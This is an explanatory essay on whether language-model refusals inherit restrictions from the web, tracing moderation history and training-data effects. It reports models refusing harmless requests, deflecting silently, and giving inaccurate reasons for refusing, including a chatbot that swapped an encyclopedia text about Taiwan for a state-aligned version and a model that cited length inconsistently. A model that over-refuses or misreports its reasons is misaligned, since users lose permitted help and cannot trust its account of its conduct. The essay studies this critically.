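# Do AI refusals inherit the web's history of content restriction?

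## The question and the four explanations of a refusal

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, and sometimes also requests for a love scene or a rude joke. The usual explanation is that the model withholds whatever could hurt someone. Another possibility is that it picked up the web's prohibitions, since most of the text it learned from comes from the web. Governments, ratings boards, platforms and payment firms were limiting what people could publish and see long before such chatbots existed, and not always to prevent harm.

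A kind of content's restriction history is the record of how strictly those bodies have limited it. If refusals follow restriction history more closely than harm, over-refusal (refusing a request when fulfilling it would do little or no harm) should be most common on topics that censors and moderators long treated as forbidden. Under-refusal (fulfilling a request when doing so would cause serious harm) should be most common for harms that no moderator ever listed.

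### How developers build an assistant

The developer starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a very large body of text and the developer adjusts the model after each attempt. This produces a base model, which continues any text it receives in a way that the training text makes likely. Nobody has yet taught it how an assistant behaves or what it must not write.

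Post-training turns the base model into an assistant and teaches it the developer's rules. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. In their procedure every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as "Illicit Wrongdoing", "Erotic" or "Privacy", and each category has a written specification that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. In the first stage a model receives the prompt together with the specification and an instruction to consult it. The researchers record its reasoning and its answer, discard the unsafe cases, and then train on the original prompt with the specification left out, so that the model learns to bring the rules to mind unaided. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and a scoring system rewards them by the formula

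r = h × s

where h measures how helpful the answer is and s how well it keeps to the specification, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer scores 0.9 for help but only 0.1 for safety: it earns 0.09. A cautious overview with 0.6 for help and 1 for safety earns 0.6. A refusal can also earn a decent reward if it offers good alternatives, because the scoring counts those as indirect help.

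Many products add a moderation classifier, a separate program that labels text by forbidden category and can block or filter it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs ChatGPT's process, in which the user sees an answer only if the model writes one and OpenAI's classifier does not flag it. A block by the classifier may look like a refusal by the model, but we can't infer from it what the model learned.

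### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a response that declines the task, openly or by deflecting, when the model could have done it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) uses the term "deflection" for a response with plenty of content (sympathy, general information, a pointer to legal channels) that still leaves the user unable to do what they asked. Deflection can be harder to notice than an open refusal. When Dai and colleagues asked the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat an encyclopedia text about Taiwan, it produced a different text, which described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China", and gave no sign that it was declining anything. Models also sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or say they will comply and then don't, so *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a response only by what it delivers.

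Researchers disagree about whether partial help counts as a refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, count a deliberately vague answer as a refusal, along with a flat no, a no with reasons and a redirection to a safer topic. Li and colleagues put partial compliance in a separate class, which made up 4% of the responses they collected. In training GPT-5, OpenAI treated a high-level answer without operational detail as the right response to many requests. A workable test is whether the answer leaves out what the person wanted. If someone asks for a drug recipe and gets an overview of the drug's chemistry, the model has refused to give the recipe, perhaps with good reason. Published refusal rates are hard to compare without knowing how each study counted partial answers.

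Requiring that the model could have done the task excludes cases where it was simply unable to, though the distinction is less sharp than it looks. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a dominant "direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity, and separate clearly only in the network's final layers. A model that says "I can't" may therefore lack the knowledge or be declining for safety reasons.

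The reason a model gives for refusing doesn't establish why it refused, either. Li and colleagues tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts, and the models justified 70% of their refusals by saying the request was wrong or harmful and only 6% by citing the company's rules. But on these prompts Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92%. Such a large gap looks like the result of different training styles. Models learn how to word refusals from post-training data. In the safety dataset that *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examines, most refusals open with a stock phrase and then give a rationale. Some rationales are also inconsistent with what the model does elsewhere. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8% of its refusals to repeat encyclopedia articles, and in one case it refused to repeat a long article on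 the persecution of Uyghurs although it had repeated more than 380 longer ones.

### Four explanations

The stated reason is weak evidence, so the explanations are better defined by what would have to change for the refusal to go away.

An absorbed norm is a tendency, learned from pretraining text, to treat certain content as forbidden. If a refusal comes from an absorbed norm, a model trained on text from a web with a different history of content restriction would not refuse. There should be some signs of the tendency before post-training, and it should appear in models that different companies trained on similar text. It should also depend more on the apparent topic of a request than on its details.

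Under the filtered training data explanation, the developer, or a website years earlier, removed the content before the model could learn from it, and restoring the text would fix the problem. This explanation predicts thin, clumsy or mistaken answers that do not improve when the user rephrases, more than it predicts open refusal. If filtering removed all the relevant content, the model is unable to answer, which falls outside the definition of a refusal. Partial filtering may still make refusal more likely, because it can leave the model with many warnings about a kind of writing to imitate and few examples of the writing itself.

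A developer rule is a restriction that the company wrote down and then trained or filtered for. If such a rule causes a refusal, the refusal would disappear if the company changed the rule and retrained the model, so refusals should differ between companies and shift when policies do. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models never to refuse unless the "chain of command", its ranking of instructions by authority, requires them to. Companies may have reasons for such rules besides preventing harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives three goals for the company's policy, one of which is to keep its licence to operate. In the same article, OpenAI concedes that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly elsewhere, so the existence of a written rule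 does not guarantee that it caused a given refusal.

A harm judgement is a decision that depends on the likely consequences of fulfilling a particular request. The answer should therefore change when the consequences change, even if the topic and wording don't, and within limits it should stay the same when only the topic or wording changes. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's earlier model o3 two questions that sought the same electrical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the one in dry technical language and flatly refused the one that began by asking how to light the charge. The blunter wording may be some evidence of bad intent, but a decision based on what the information could do would have treated the two requests much more alike.

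These explanations can all be true of one refusal. An absorbed norm may make a rule easier to train, and a rule may direct the model to judge harm. Under OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing, for example, the model must judge whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", so it may give a broad overview of car thieves' methods but not a working guide. A refusal learned from the web can still reflect a judgement of harm, because a model's knowledge of consequences also comes largely from text. An absorbed norm differs in that the model refuses what the norm prohibits even where the consequences are slight.

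### The inheritance claim as an argument

Put as an argument, the claim that refusals inherit the web's restrictions has four premises:

1. Restriction on the web followed more than harm.
2. It left traces in the text that developers used for pretraining.
3. Models learn from those traces to refuse.
4. The tendency survives post-training, and the resulting refusals depart from harm judgement.

Each premise can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A takedown may leave a gap in the record where the claim requires a visible warning. A model may learn to describe a taboo without learning to follow it, which is why the behaviour of base models bears directly on the third premise. Post-training may overwrite whatever the model absorbed. Because the probabilities multiply, someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only about a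 41% chance (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

A weaker version drops the third premise. The base model may absorb no habit of refusing, while the people who write the company's rules adopt categories that platforms had used for years. Refusals would then inherit the web's history of restriction through those rules. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, compared the moderation policies of 14 American text and image generators with those of online communities and found them similar in what they forbid and in how they set out detection and penalties. This similarity makes the weaker version plausible but doesn't establish it, since two sets of lawyers facing the same dangers could write similar policies without either copying the other. If only the weaker version is right, the company can revise its rules and retrain the model, whereas the strong version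 would require changing the pretraining text or undoing its effects.

### One pair of requests

In a hypothetical example, a novelist asks for a sex scene between two consenting adults, and another user asks for a letter pressing a frail relative to change a will in the user's favour. Publishers and platforms have long restricted such scenes, although writing one does little harm. Moderators have rarely had reason to look for such letters, which could deprive the relative of their independence and someone else of an inheritance.

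| Explanation | Sex scene for the novel | Letter about the will |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed norm | Refuses or fades out early, whatever the plot | Writes it, as ordinary family correspondence |
| Filtered training data | Tries, but the prose is thin or evasive | Writes it fluently |
| Developer rule | Depends on the company, the date and the setting | Depends on whether a broad rule reaches it |
| Harm judgement | Writes it | Declines the pressure, suggests independent legal advice |

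The developer-rule row is the least definite, as OpenAI's rules show. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version listed erotica as sensitive content that the model may produce in appropriate contexts. The October 2025 version limits its absolute ban on sexual content to content involving minors, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further revision in August 2026, so a refusal of the scene would have to be checked against the rule in force that day. The October version also forbids detailed steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people. That rule might cover the letter if the model applies it to a warm note to an aunt, though the examples it gives are weapons and drug synthesis.

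If a model refused the scene but wrote the letter, that would suggest it judges harm poorly. It would not show that the model had absorbed the web's norms, because a strict rule on erotica and no effective rule on family pressure would produce the same two answers. Telling an absorbed norm from a rule requires other evidence, such as how the model behaved before post-training or whether its answers changed when the policy did.

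The absorbed-norm prediction for the letter also needs a caveat. The web contains a good deal of writing, in legal advice columns and elsewhere, that condemns exploiting old people. A model that declined the letter might have learned to do so from that writing, and this would count as learning about harm rather than inheriting a restriction.

### Why most categories cannot decide the matter

Most forbidden requests don't help tell these explanations apart. For example, platforms remove instructions for violent attacks, companies write rules against them, and the harm is obvious, so every explanation predicts that a model will refuse or at least fail to help. In the study by Li and colleagues, models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes, which fits all of the explanations. If two hypotheses make a refusal equally likely, no number of such refusals will change the odds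 between them.

The informative cases are those where the level of restriction doesn't match the level of harm, as in the pair above. Content that people restricted heavily despite little harm is fairly easy to find, because the restrictions left a record. Serious harm that escaped restriction is harder to find, and the usual way of building tests makes it harder still. Li and colleagues, for instance, sorted candidate prompts with a 14-category moderation classifier and kept only those it labelled unsafe. That makes sense for studying how models refuse, but the filter could easily exclude a letter about a will, and with it the under-refusals that the inheritance claim predicts.

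## What the web restricted, and for what reasons

The first premise of the inheritance claim is true only if restrictions on the web depended on more than harm. People who restrict content nearly always say they are preventing harm, so their stated reasons are weak evidence. More useful evidence is what they stood to lose by leaving the content up, and whether the restrictions ever changed when the harm had not.

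### Age ratings

The American film industry introduced its age ratings in November 1968. The games industry followed in 1994 with the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), after Senate hearings on violent games. Film raters treat language, sex and violence differently. A film that uses the strongest sexual swear word once gets at least a PG-13, which warns the parents of younger children. A second use normally gets it an R, which requires anyone under 17 to come with an adult. Sexual nudity generally gets an R too. For violence, the raters judge whether it is realistic, extreme or persistent, which gives them far more discretion than counting swear words does.

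Ratings can be oddly lenient toward violence. *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (Bushman et al., 2013) coded violent scenes in top-selling films released between 1950 and 2012. It found that gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, and since 2009 had matched or exceeded the level in R-rated films. The game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, in which players can shoot police officers and passers-by, had an ESRB rating for ages 17 and over. In July 2005 the board raised it to Adults Only because players had found a way to unlock a hidden sex scene, and large American chains stopped selling the game.

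Ratings of the same product also vary with the questionnaire its developer fills in. *QwenSafe* (Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2026) compared app ratings in Australia. *The Sims FreePlay* was rated R18+ on Android, because of simulated gambling and in-game purchases. Apple's store rated it 15+ and cited sexual content, nudity, alcohol and tobacco, among other things, although the harm to a child playing the game, if any, would be the same on either phone. Under the Apple scheme in force when the researchers collected their data, even infrequent nudity ruled out a rating below 12+, whereas an Android game with very mild nudity could still be rated G, for general audiences.

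### What the law made risky

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) does not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. It also shields a site that removes, in good faith, material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable" (statute text, govinfo), even if the Constitution protects that material. American sites could therefore leave up or remove most lawful content at little legal risk, and their decisions depended more on business and taste than on law.

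These protections are weakening. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 gives sites a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, a critic of the ruling, argues on Techdirt that the law's main value lay in getting bad cases thrown out early. If he is right, hosting anything that might provoke a lawsuit has become more expensive, even if the lawsuit would fail.

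Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a site that hosts users' material avoids damages for copyright infringement only if it removes the material promptly after a rights holder sends a valid notice. The user can reply with a counter-notice, and the site restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the rights holder sues. Sites have a financial reason to obey even bad notices, because ignoring a valid one could be very costly and removing material costs them almost nothing. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests. More than a quarter raised clear questions about their validity, and about one in 25 targeted material that did not match the work named in the request.

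In March 2018 Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, a law against online sex trafficking that also narrowed Section 230. Anyone who ran a website to promote or facilitate prostitution now faced up to ten years in prison (Samuelson 2018, *Craigslist Removes 'Personals' Section After Congress Passes Sex Trafficking Bill*). Within two days Craigslist, a classified-ads site, had taken down its entire US personals section, which carried dating and friendship ads and some escort listings, saying it "can't take such risk". Sophos reported that in the same week Reddit banned forums for certain transactions, including paid services involving physical sexual contact.

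An example with invented figures shows why a site might remove so much. Suppose one free dating ad in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs the site $10 million. Each ad then has an expected cost of $100 and brings in no fee to offset it. Unless the site can cheaply identify the dangerous ad, its best option is to close the section. The legislators were responding to a grave harm, but in this example closing the section removes 99,999 harmless ads for every dangerous one.

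It isn't clear that FOSTA reduced trafficking either. *Sex Trafficking*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that many people who ran sites for commercial sex moved them overseas, which made it harder for investigators to gather tips and evidence. Federal authorities had seized Backpage, the largest such site, in the month FOSTA became law, so the GAO could not attribute these changes to the law alone. By March 2021 prosecutors had brought only one case under the law's new criminal provision, though sites had removed lawful material for fear of prosecution.

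### App stores, advertisers and payment firms

Companies that neither wrote nor hosted the content have also decided what stays online. In November 2018 Apple removed the blogging site Tumblr from its app store after child sexual abuse images appeared on the site. On 3 December Tumblr announced a ban, effective two weeks later, on pictures and videos of sex acts, genitals or "female-presenting nipples". Abuse images were already illegal and against Tumblr's rules, but the new ban also covered lawful pictures of adults. Users soon found that Tumblr's software was flagging harmless images, including pictures of fully clothed people. Tumblr continued to allow written erotica, which matters for language models because restricting sexual pictures need not remove sexual writing from the web.

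Advertisers have mostly affected what people can earn from content. After newspapers found advertisements running beside extremist videos in 2017, large companies stopped buying space on YouTube, and YouTube tightened its rules on which videos could carry advertising. It later limited the income of videos with strong swearing in the first few seconds, then dropped that limit in July 2025, although swearing had not become less harmful. YouTube said advertisers had wanted distance between their brands and the swearing, but could now choose how much to accept.

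Payment firms can restrict a kind of content without hosting any of it, since few shops can manage without card payments. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub after a *New York Times* column described videos of child abuse there. Pornhub then removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders. Mastercard's rules extend well beyond illegal material. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* quotes Rule 5.12.7, which forbids any transaction that "in the sole discretion of the Corporation" may damage its goodwill. The rule's examples include images of non-consensual sexual behaviour, but it also covers anything else Mastercard considers unacceptable to sell under its brand. A bank that fails to act on a complaint risks a substantial penalty.

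Game stores came under this pressure in July 2025. On 11 July Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, asked payment firms to stop serving platforms that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse, according to 404 Media. Four days later Steam, the largest store for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content". The new rule requires developers to comply with the standards of payment processors and financial institutions, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. On 23 July itch.io, a store popular with independent developers, delisted every game marked NSFW ("not safe for work"). GamesRadar's *It might be porn games now, but they won't stop there* found no clear principle behind either store's removals.

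Mastercard denied responsibility, saying that it had not evaluated any game and that it allows all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, told PC Gamer that the payment processors had specifically cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, and that Mastercard had declined to speak to Valve directly. Both accounts could be true, because Mastercard writes the rules and leaves banks and processors to apply them. GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) offers better evidence of the motive, reporting that itch.io then began to list adult games again if they were free. A scene can do the same harm in a free game as in a paid one, but no payment firm handles the free game, which suggests that itch.io was responding to payment firms rather than to harm.

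Banks have restricted whole industries for similar reasons. OCC (2025) reports preliminary findings by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, on the policies of the nine largest national banks between 2020 and 2023. At some of these banks, certain lines of business refused some services to companies selling adult media or required extra review. Across the industries it examined, the OCC found that banks often acted to protect their reputation and not because of financial or legal risk. One bank singled out sectors with "historically negative connotations". The OCC had a strong incentive to look for such cases because it was carrying out a presidential order against "debanking", but the banks' own documents are strong evidence.

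Policy has since moved in the other direction, though perhaps not far for adult businesses. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Debanking Report May Pave Way to Porn Payments* (2026) suggested that the position of the OCC, a US bank regulator, might give them access to payments they had long lacked. However, when the OCC announced its full report in October 2026, the industries it listed included coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets but not adult entertainment (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, wrote to PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard about customers' political and religious views.

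### What software can find

A platform with billions of posts relies on software to find most of what it removes, so how well it enforces a rule depends on how well software can recognise what the rule forbids. The oldest method is a keyword blocklist, which blocks any text containing a listed word or string of letters. In 1996 AOL's filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. A blocklist ignores context, so it can block a victim's report of a slur as well as the slur itself, or advice on breast cancer as well as pornography. Blocklists are still fast and cheap to run, and AI developers have also used them to clean training text.

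Zhang, Shafaei and colleagues (2021), in *From None to Severe*, give some idea of which subjects are easiest to detect in text. They trained models to predict, from dialogue alone, how severely users of the film site IMDB had rated a film's sex, violence, swearing, drug use and frightening scenes. Each subject had between about 4,400 and 6,600 films. The researchers scored predictions by F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The best model for each subject scored as follows:

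| Subject | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Swearing | 67 |
| Violence | 56 |
| Frightening scenes | 52 |
| Sex and nudity | 46 |
| Alcohol, drugs and smoking | 44 |

Swearing is the only one of the five categories that consists entirely of words. Much of the sex and drinking happens on screen without anyone mentioning it, so the other four scores would presumably rise if the models were also given the images.

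Nudity in pictures is relatively easy to detect. In April 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that it was much easier to build a system to detect a nipple than one to recognise hate speech. Facebook reported that in the first three months of that year it acted on 21 million pieces of adult nudity or sexual activity and found 96% of them before any user complained. It acted on 2.5 million pieces of hate speech and found only 38% of them first. Detection has improved greatly since then, but platforms' rules and users' expectations took shape when nudity was much easier to detect than hate speech. Manipulation in a private message is even harder to detect, because the message may contain no suspicious words and its meaning depends on the relationship between the people involved.

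### What the removal counts measure

Spam is by far the largest category in most platforms' counts. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam on Facebook, more than 100 times the roughly 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct. It also removed about a billion fake accounts. These figures are a poor measure of how seriously anyone regards spam. A single automated operation can produce millions of nearly identical posts, and software that recognises one copy can remove them all. Each copy counts as one action, the same as a threat that a moderator spent ten minutes considering.

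The European Union's figures cover more companies. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, and the European Commission publishes these in the DSA Transparency Database. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reports an estimate that more than 99.8% of the statements cite the platform's own terms rather than a law. Platforms may find it easier to cite one contract than the laws of 27 countries, even when the content is also illegal. The estimate shows that private rules are the immediate ground for almost all recorded removals, but not why platforms adopted those rules.

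The database is less useful for finding out what platforms removed. Platforms must assign each statement one of 17 categories, and 14 of these name a kind of harmful or illegal content, such as scams or self-harm. Adult sexual material and nudity are examples in a catch-all category for other breaches of the platform's terms, although they also overlap with categories such as the protection of minors. A platform can therefore report removing nudity without claiming that it harmed anyone.

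Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, sort passages from the written rules of 31 services into these categories. The catch-all received 1,330 of the 6,225 labels, intellectual property 753, protection of minors 557, violence 220 and self-harm 101. These are only rough counts of rules. In a check of 75 passages, a human reader agreed with about 30% of the specific labels. Intellectual property, which mostly protects owners' income, received more labels than violence and self-harm together.

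Comparisons between companies are no more reliable. TikTok reports nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X, a gap too large for user behaviour alone to explain. The EU's database has separate fields for whether software found the content and whether software made the decision, and *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) uses both to audit moderation during an election. Platforms do not always fill them in consistently. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) cites research in which Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but none in the database. What the rules forbade and who enforced them are a better guide to how strictly the web restricted a subject than how many items platforms removed.

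### Rules that companies reversed

Covid-19 offers mixed evidence that restriction closely followed harm, meaning that rules changed mainly when the harm changed or when people learned more about it. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that people had made the virus. It stopped on 26 May, the day President Biden announced that he had ordered intelligence agencies to look further into the virus's origin. The evidence was uncertain in both months, but by May the claim had become respectable. YouTube had removed more than a million videos for dangerous Covid misinformation by August 2021. It dropped its separate Covid rules in December 2024 and said in September 2025 that it would let some banned creators return. Twitter stopped enforcing its Covid policy in November 2022, a month after Elon Musk bought the company.

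A defender of these companies could argue that false medical advice was more dangerous in 2020, when there was no vaccine, than in 2024. That is a good defence of relaxing the rules on treatments and vaccines over time, but a weaker one for the rules on the virus's origin, because beliefs about the origin affected how people protected themselves much less.

On 7 January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on immigration and gender. The new rules allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation or gender identity, which the old rules had forbidden. Meta also limited its automatic searches to illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, and left lesser violations mainly to user reports. It estimated that 10 to 20% of its removals had been mistakes. That error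 rate is a legitimate reason to cut back on automatic removal, but it doesn't explain why Meta began to allow a particular insult, a change it justified by saying its rules had become "out of touch with mainstream discourse".

### Whose speech the rules caught

Moderation also affected some groups more than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for offensiveness. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In a second experiment, labellers who were told which dialect a tweet was probably in were less likely to call it offensive. This suggests that labellers had been misreading the dialect, though the study tested the researchers' own classifiers and not the ones platforms were using.

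Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, put tweets through Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity. Many drag performers' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The performers used words such as "bitch" affectionately or as a joke, while the white nationalists often expressed hostility in polite language. Like the dialect study, this one shows what a filter would do if a platform relied on it. Platforms rely on such filters to varying degrees.

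Evidence about actual removals comes mostly from users. In surveys by Haimson and colleagues (*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, 2021), conservatives, transgender people and Black people all reported more removals than others did. Conservatives' removed posts included misinformation and hate speech. Transgender users often lost posts that a site had classed as adult but that, by their account, followed its rules. Black users often lost posts about racism. Self-reports cannot show who broke a rule, but the differences in content suggest that the removals had different causes.

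Errors are easier to identify in the removal of health images, because the rules allowed such images. In October 2020 a woman in Brazil posted photographs on Instagram showing the symptoms of breast cancer, as part of an awareness campaign. Instagram's software removed the post for nudity, although the company's policy allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews such decisions, overturned the removal in January 2021 and noted that the software had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. One case cannot show how common such errors were, but nobody disputed that this post was harmless and useful. Mothers had been protesting against Facebook's removal of breastfeeding photographs since at least 2008.

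### Where restriction did follow harm

Some of these restrictions also addressed real harm. Child sexual abuse images injure the children they show, and platforms, payment firms and criminal law all forbid them. The same is true to a lesser extent of intimate images shared without the subject's consent, which American platforms have had to remove within 48 hours of a valid request since May 2026. Liability can also make a company take a real harm seriously. In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that Visa must face claims that it profited from child abuse material on Pornhub (McGrady 2026, *Court*; Law360, *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn*). The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true, but if they are, pressure on payment firms protected people whom the site had failed.

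Much of the restriction on content that does adults no harm is also meant to protect minors. A sex scene in a novel for adults may not suit a ten-year-old, so an age rating can reflect harm even where a ban would not. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that violent scenes may make young people more aggressive and less empathetic, which is a reason to rate violence but hardly a reason to rate it more leniently than swearing. Governments are now asking sites to find out which users are children. Australia has set a minimum age of 16 for designated social media platforms, and in June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites. In June 2026 Congress was preparing to vote on the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills. Joe Mullin, a critic of the package, argues on Techdirt that many companies would respond with restrictive age checks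 across their entire platforms.

Harm is a strong reason to restrict images of real victims and material that reaches children. It is a much weaker reason to restrict fiction that adults write for other adults, swearing, and health information. Restrictions on these often began with a real danger and spread to whatever looked similar, because the company making the decision faced consequences for missing something harmful and almost none for removing something harmless. Someone who later read only the rules would see that society treated the whole category as suspect, but not how little of it had been dangerous.

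The table below is an overall judgement of how strictly large American and European platforms, and the firms they depend on, have restricted each kind of content since about 2015. It leaves out political criticism, which some governments restrict by law.

| Category | Strictness of restriction | Main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Total ban | Harm to victims; criminal law |
| Intimate images shared without consent | Very strict, more so since 2025 | Harm to victims; liability |
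| Ads for sexual services | Very strict in the US since 2018 | Liability, after concern about trafficking |
| Sexual images of consenting adults | Strict on most large platforms; age limits elsewhere | Minors; app stores and payment firms |
| Written sexual fiction for adults | Moderate and uneven | Payment firms' and shops' reputations |
| Swearing | Mild: higher age ratings, less advertising | Advertisers; minors; ease of detection |
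| Violence in fiction | Mild: age ratings | Minors |
| Copyrighted material | Strict once the owner complains | Liability |
| Spam and fake accounts | Very strict; the largest counts | Keeping the service usable; ease of detection |
| Hateful speech | Strict until 2025, then looser at Meta | Harm to targets; advertisers; politics |
| Medical misinformation | Strict in 2020–22, then much looser | Harm; public and political pressure |
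| Manipulation in private messages, such as pressure over a will | Hardly any | None: moderators rarely see it |

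## What restriction leaves in the training text

Restriction can affect pretraining text in three ways. It produces text about rules, such as site policies, content warnings, removal notices and moderators' replies to people whose posts they deleted. It leaves gaps where the restricted content used to be. A body that both restricts publication and publishes, such as a government with its own newspapers, also adds a surplus of the text it prefers.

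The inheritance claim depends mostly on text about rules, because that is where training data could include statements that something is forbidden or examples of someone declining to provide it. But researchers have much better evidence about the gaps and the surplus.

### Text about rules

Forum rules state prohibitions plainly. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) gives examples from Reddit. Under one rule, empty posts "will be automatically removed", and another forbids spam and self-promotion. A model trained on enough of this text could learn which subjects attract prohibitions and how people word those prohibitions.

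*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how much such text there is. It sorts a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) by topic and format. Legal notices make up 0.6% of the corpus, or about 1.2 billion tokens. That category includes terms of service, but also privacy policies, disclaimers and software licences, which mostly have nothing to do with forbidden content. It leaves out moderators' replies, which would count as comment sections. The figure is also rough, because a small model assigned the labels by imitating a larger one. For the format it handled worst, it got about a fifth of the pages wrong, even among pages the larger model had labelled with high confidence.

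Developers delete some text about rules when they clean a corpus. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), the makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, removed every line containing phrases such as "terms of use", "privacy policy" or "use cookies", because so many pages carried the same notices. *FineWeb-zhtw* (2024) describes a similar rule for a corpus in Traditional Chinese. But when Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues tried C4's rule on web text in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), it removed only a small share of the tokens, less than 0.5%.

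Other cleaning steps may remove more of it by accident. C4 leaves out pages with fewer than five sentences, so it would not include a page that says only that a video is no longer available. *Dolma* (2024) describes deleting repeated paragraphs from the web pages in an open corpus of three trillion tokens, so a warning that appears word for word on thousands of sites may survive only once. The corpus also leaves out Reddit comments with under 500 characters or fewer than three votes, and a moderator's short note about a deleted post would often fail on both counts.

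No one appears to have published a count of content warnings, removal notices or refusal phrases in any open pretraining corpus. *Harnessing Webpage UIs for Text-Rich Visual Understanding* (2024) comes close to a count of blocked pages. It reports removing about 10% of the websites collected, but that figure combines sites showing error messages such as "403 Forbidden" with sites containing pornography, gambling or violence.

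Counting refusal phrases in web training text would not be hard. *Refuse without Refusal* matches a list of them against safety-training data, and the same search would work on C4 and FineWeb, which are both public. Researchers would also need to know when each page was written, because people have posted many chatbot answers online since 2022. A model that learned to refuse from those answers would be inheriting a developer's rule rather than an older restriction on the web.

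### Surplus text from governments

The best causal evidence that control over publishing changes a model's answers concerns Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for wording from two collections of text that the Chinese state had written or selected. The collections held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. A document counted as a match when it shared enough five-word sequences with a state text.

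The researchers searched roughly 190 million documents and found 3.1 million, or 1.64%, that matched state text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. The total is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but that comparison is a little unfair because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web and only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have let most of the text through.

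Companies rarely publish what they train on, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorized phrases from state media. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state media, gave each model the first ten words and checked how closely it completed the rest. The GPT and Claude models came very close to the original wording for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web text. These models had very probably seen state media in training. The team later tested newer models, which completed substantially more of the phrases.

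To test whether such text changes answers, the team took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news about similar topics from state-controlled media, and a third on a random sample of other web pages. All of them then had the same post-training in English. The team used GPT-4o to compare their answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a version trained on no extra Chinese text.

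After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets of documents had a smaller effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version with no extra training text answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

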